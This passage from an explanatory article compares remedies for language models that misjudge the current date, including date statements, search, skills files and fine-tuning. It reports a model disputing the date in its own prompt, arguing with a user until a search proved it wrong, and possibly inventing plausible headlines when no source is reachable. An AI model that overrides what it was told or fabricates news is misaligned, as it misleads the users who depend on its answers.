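Later models may have more flexible instructions. A reply in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* quotes hidden text for GPT-5.2 that lets developers override its defaults. The quoted text contains no date, which may be why GPT-5.2 accepted the developer's date without mentioning a conflict.

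OpenAI's explanation of the Spec also includes the principle that a model acting on someone's behalf should minimise irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones. A model that can't tell whether a contract has expired could follow this by archiving the contract instead of deleting it. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to admit what it doesn't know and to behave as if the consequences may be real. General principles like these can help a model act sensibly when it is unsure of the date, but they don't supply the date or correct a wrong cutoff.

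### How the remedies compare

The evidence for each remedy differs in quality as well as in what it measures.

| Remedy | Evidence that it helps | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| State the present date | Users report better search queries. | Gemini 3.0 Pro doubted a date in its own prompt. |
| State the cutoff | OpenAI gave this as its reason for the GPT-4o mini sentence. | A wrong cutoff can hide real knowledge. |
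| Require a search | In daily news tests, accuracy was 31 to 46 points lower without search. | Models may find old pages or accept false claims. |
| Supply the new facts | Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from just over 70% to 90% on Google's coding tests. | Someone must choose the facts and keep them current. |
| Train on suitable examples | Replacing 7% of the example answers removed Gemini's date disbelief. | No one has shown that the trained model still rejects false documents. |
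| Teach the model about its own situation | Recent models can reason from their cutoff to a later release. | There is little direct evidence that this changes how they treat news. |

Stating the date takes little effort and is worth doing in most programs, but the evidence that it helps is mostly anecdotal. The Stanford study found that changing the year in the prompt affects what a model states more readily than how it uses tenses. One commenter in the Cursor thread warned that an added date could cause problems when the prompt and attached files contain other dates. A label such as "today's date, from the system clock" should help the model tell the present date from a document date.

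Search has the best evidence of working, but it isn't sufficient. In *Gemini api 2.5 flash does old web search*, a user who had set up the model to search complains that it said the 2025 Super Bowl hadn't happened yet. The report doesn't show whether the model failed to search, found an old page or ignored a good one. Google's cloud guide suggests a check that would help in the first case. The model must first verify that it can reach a source, such as a newspaper's home page, and stop if it can't, because it may otherwise invent plausible headlines.

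Giving models facts directly works well in a narrow field. Programmers increasingly give coding models "skills", which are files of instructions and current information for a particular task. In a talk summarised in Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*, a Google engineer reported that skills cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's failure rate from a little under 30% to about 10%. The engineer attributed the model's fairly good score without skills to a more recent cutoff and supervised fine-tuning, but the summary doesn't separate their effects.

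Skills also go out of date. The skills.sh copy of Google's *Gemini API Development Skill* lists Gemini 3 models as current and includes the instruction that its rules "override your training data". That was useful for a model whose training data stopped at Gemini 2. But once a newer generation comes out, an old copy of the file may lead a newer model to choose an older product than it would have chosen from memory. The file links to an online documentation index that the model can check. Developers could make the skill safer still by dating each rule and telling the model to prefer it only over older information.

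Training, unlike a list of facts, can change how a model treats unfamiliar dates in general. Google DeepMind's experiment with replaced answers is the best evidence for this, but it measured only whether the model doubted the year while summarising documents. A developer using this method would also need to test whether the model believes false claims too readily, with true and false articles from before and after the cutoff.

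Teaching a model about its own situation would mean training it on the reasoning as well as the answers. Its training text could explain how long developers take to release and retire models, and that the same timing applies to the model itself. Recent models can already do some of this reasoning when a task requires it. But in its argument with Karpathy, Gemini 3 didn't use this reasoning until a web search had proved the model wrong.

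To test whether explanations add anything, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on examples of good answers about recent documents, another on explanations of how developers build and release models, and a third on both. They would compare all three with the original model, leaving the date out of half the test prompts. If the explanations work, the copy trained only on them should accept more genuine news than the original, even when the prompt omits the date, without accepting more false news.
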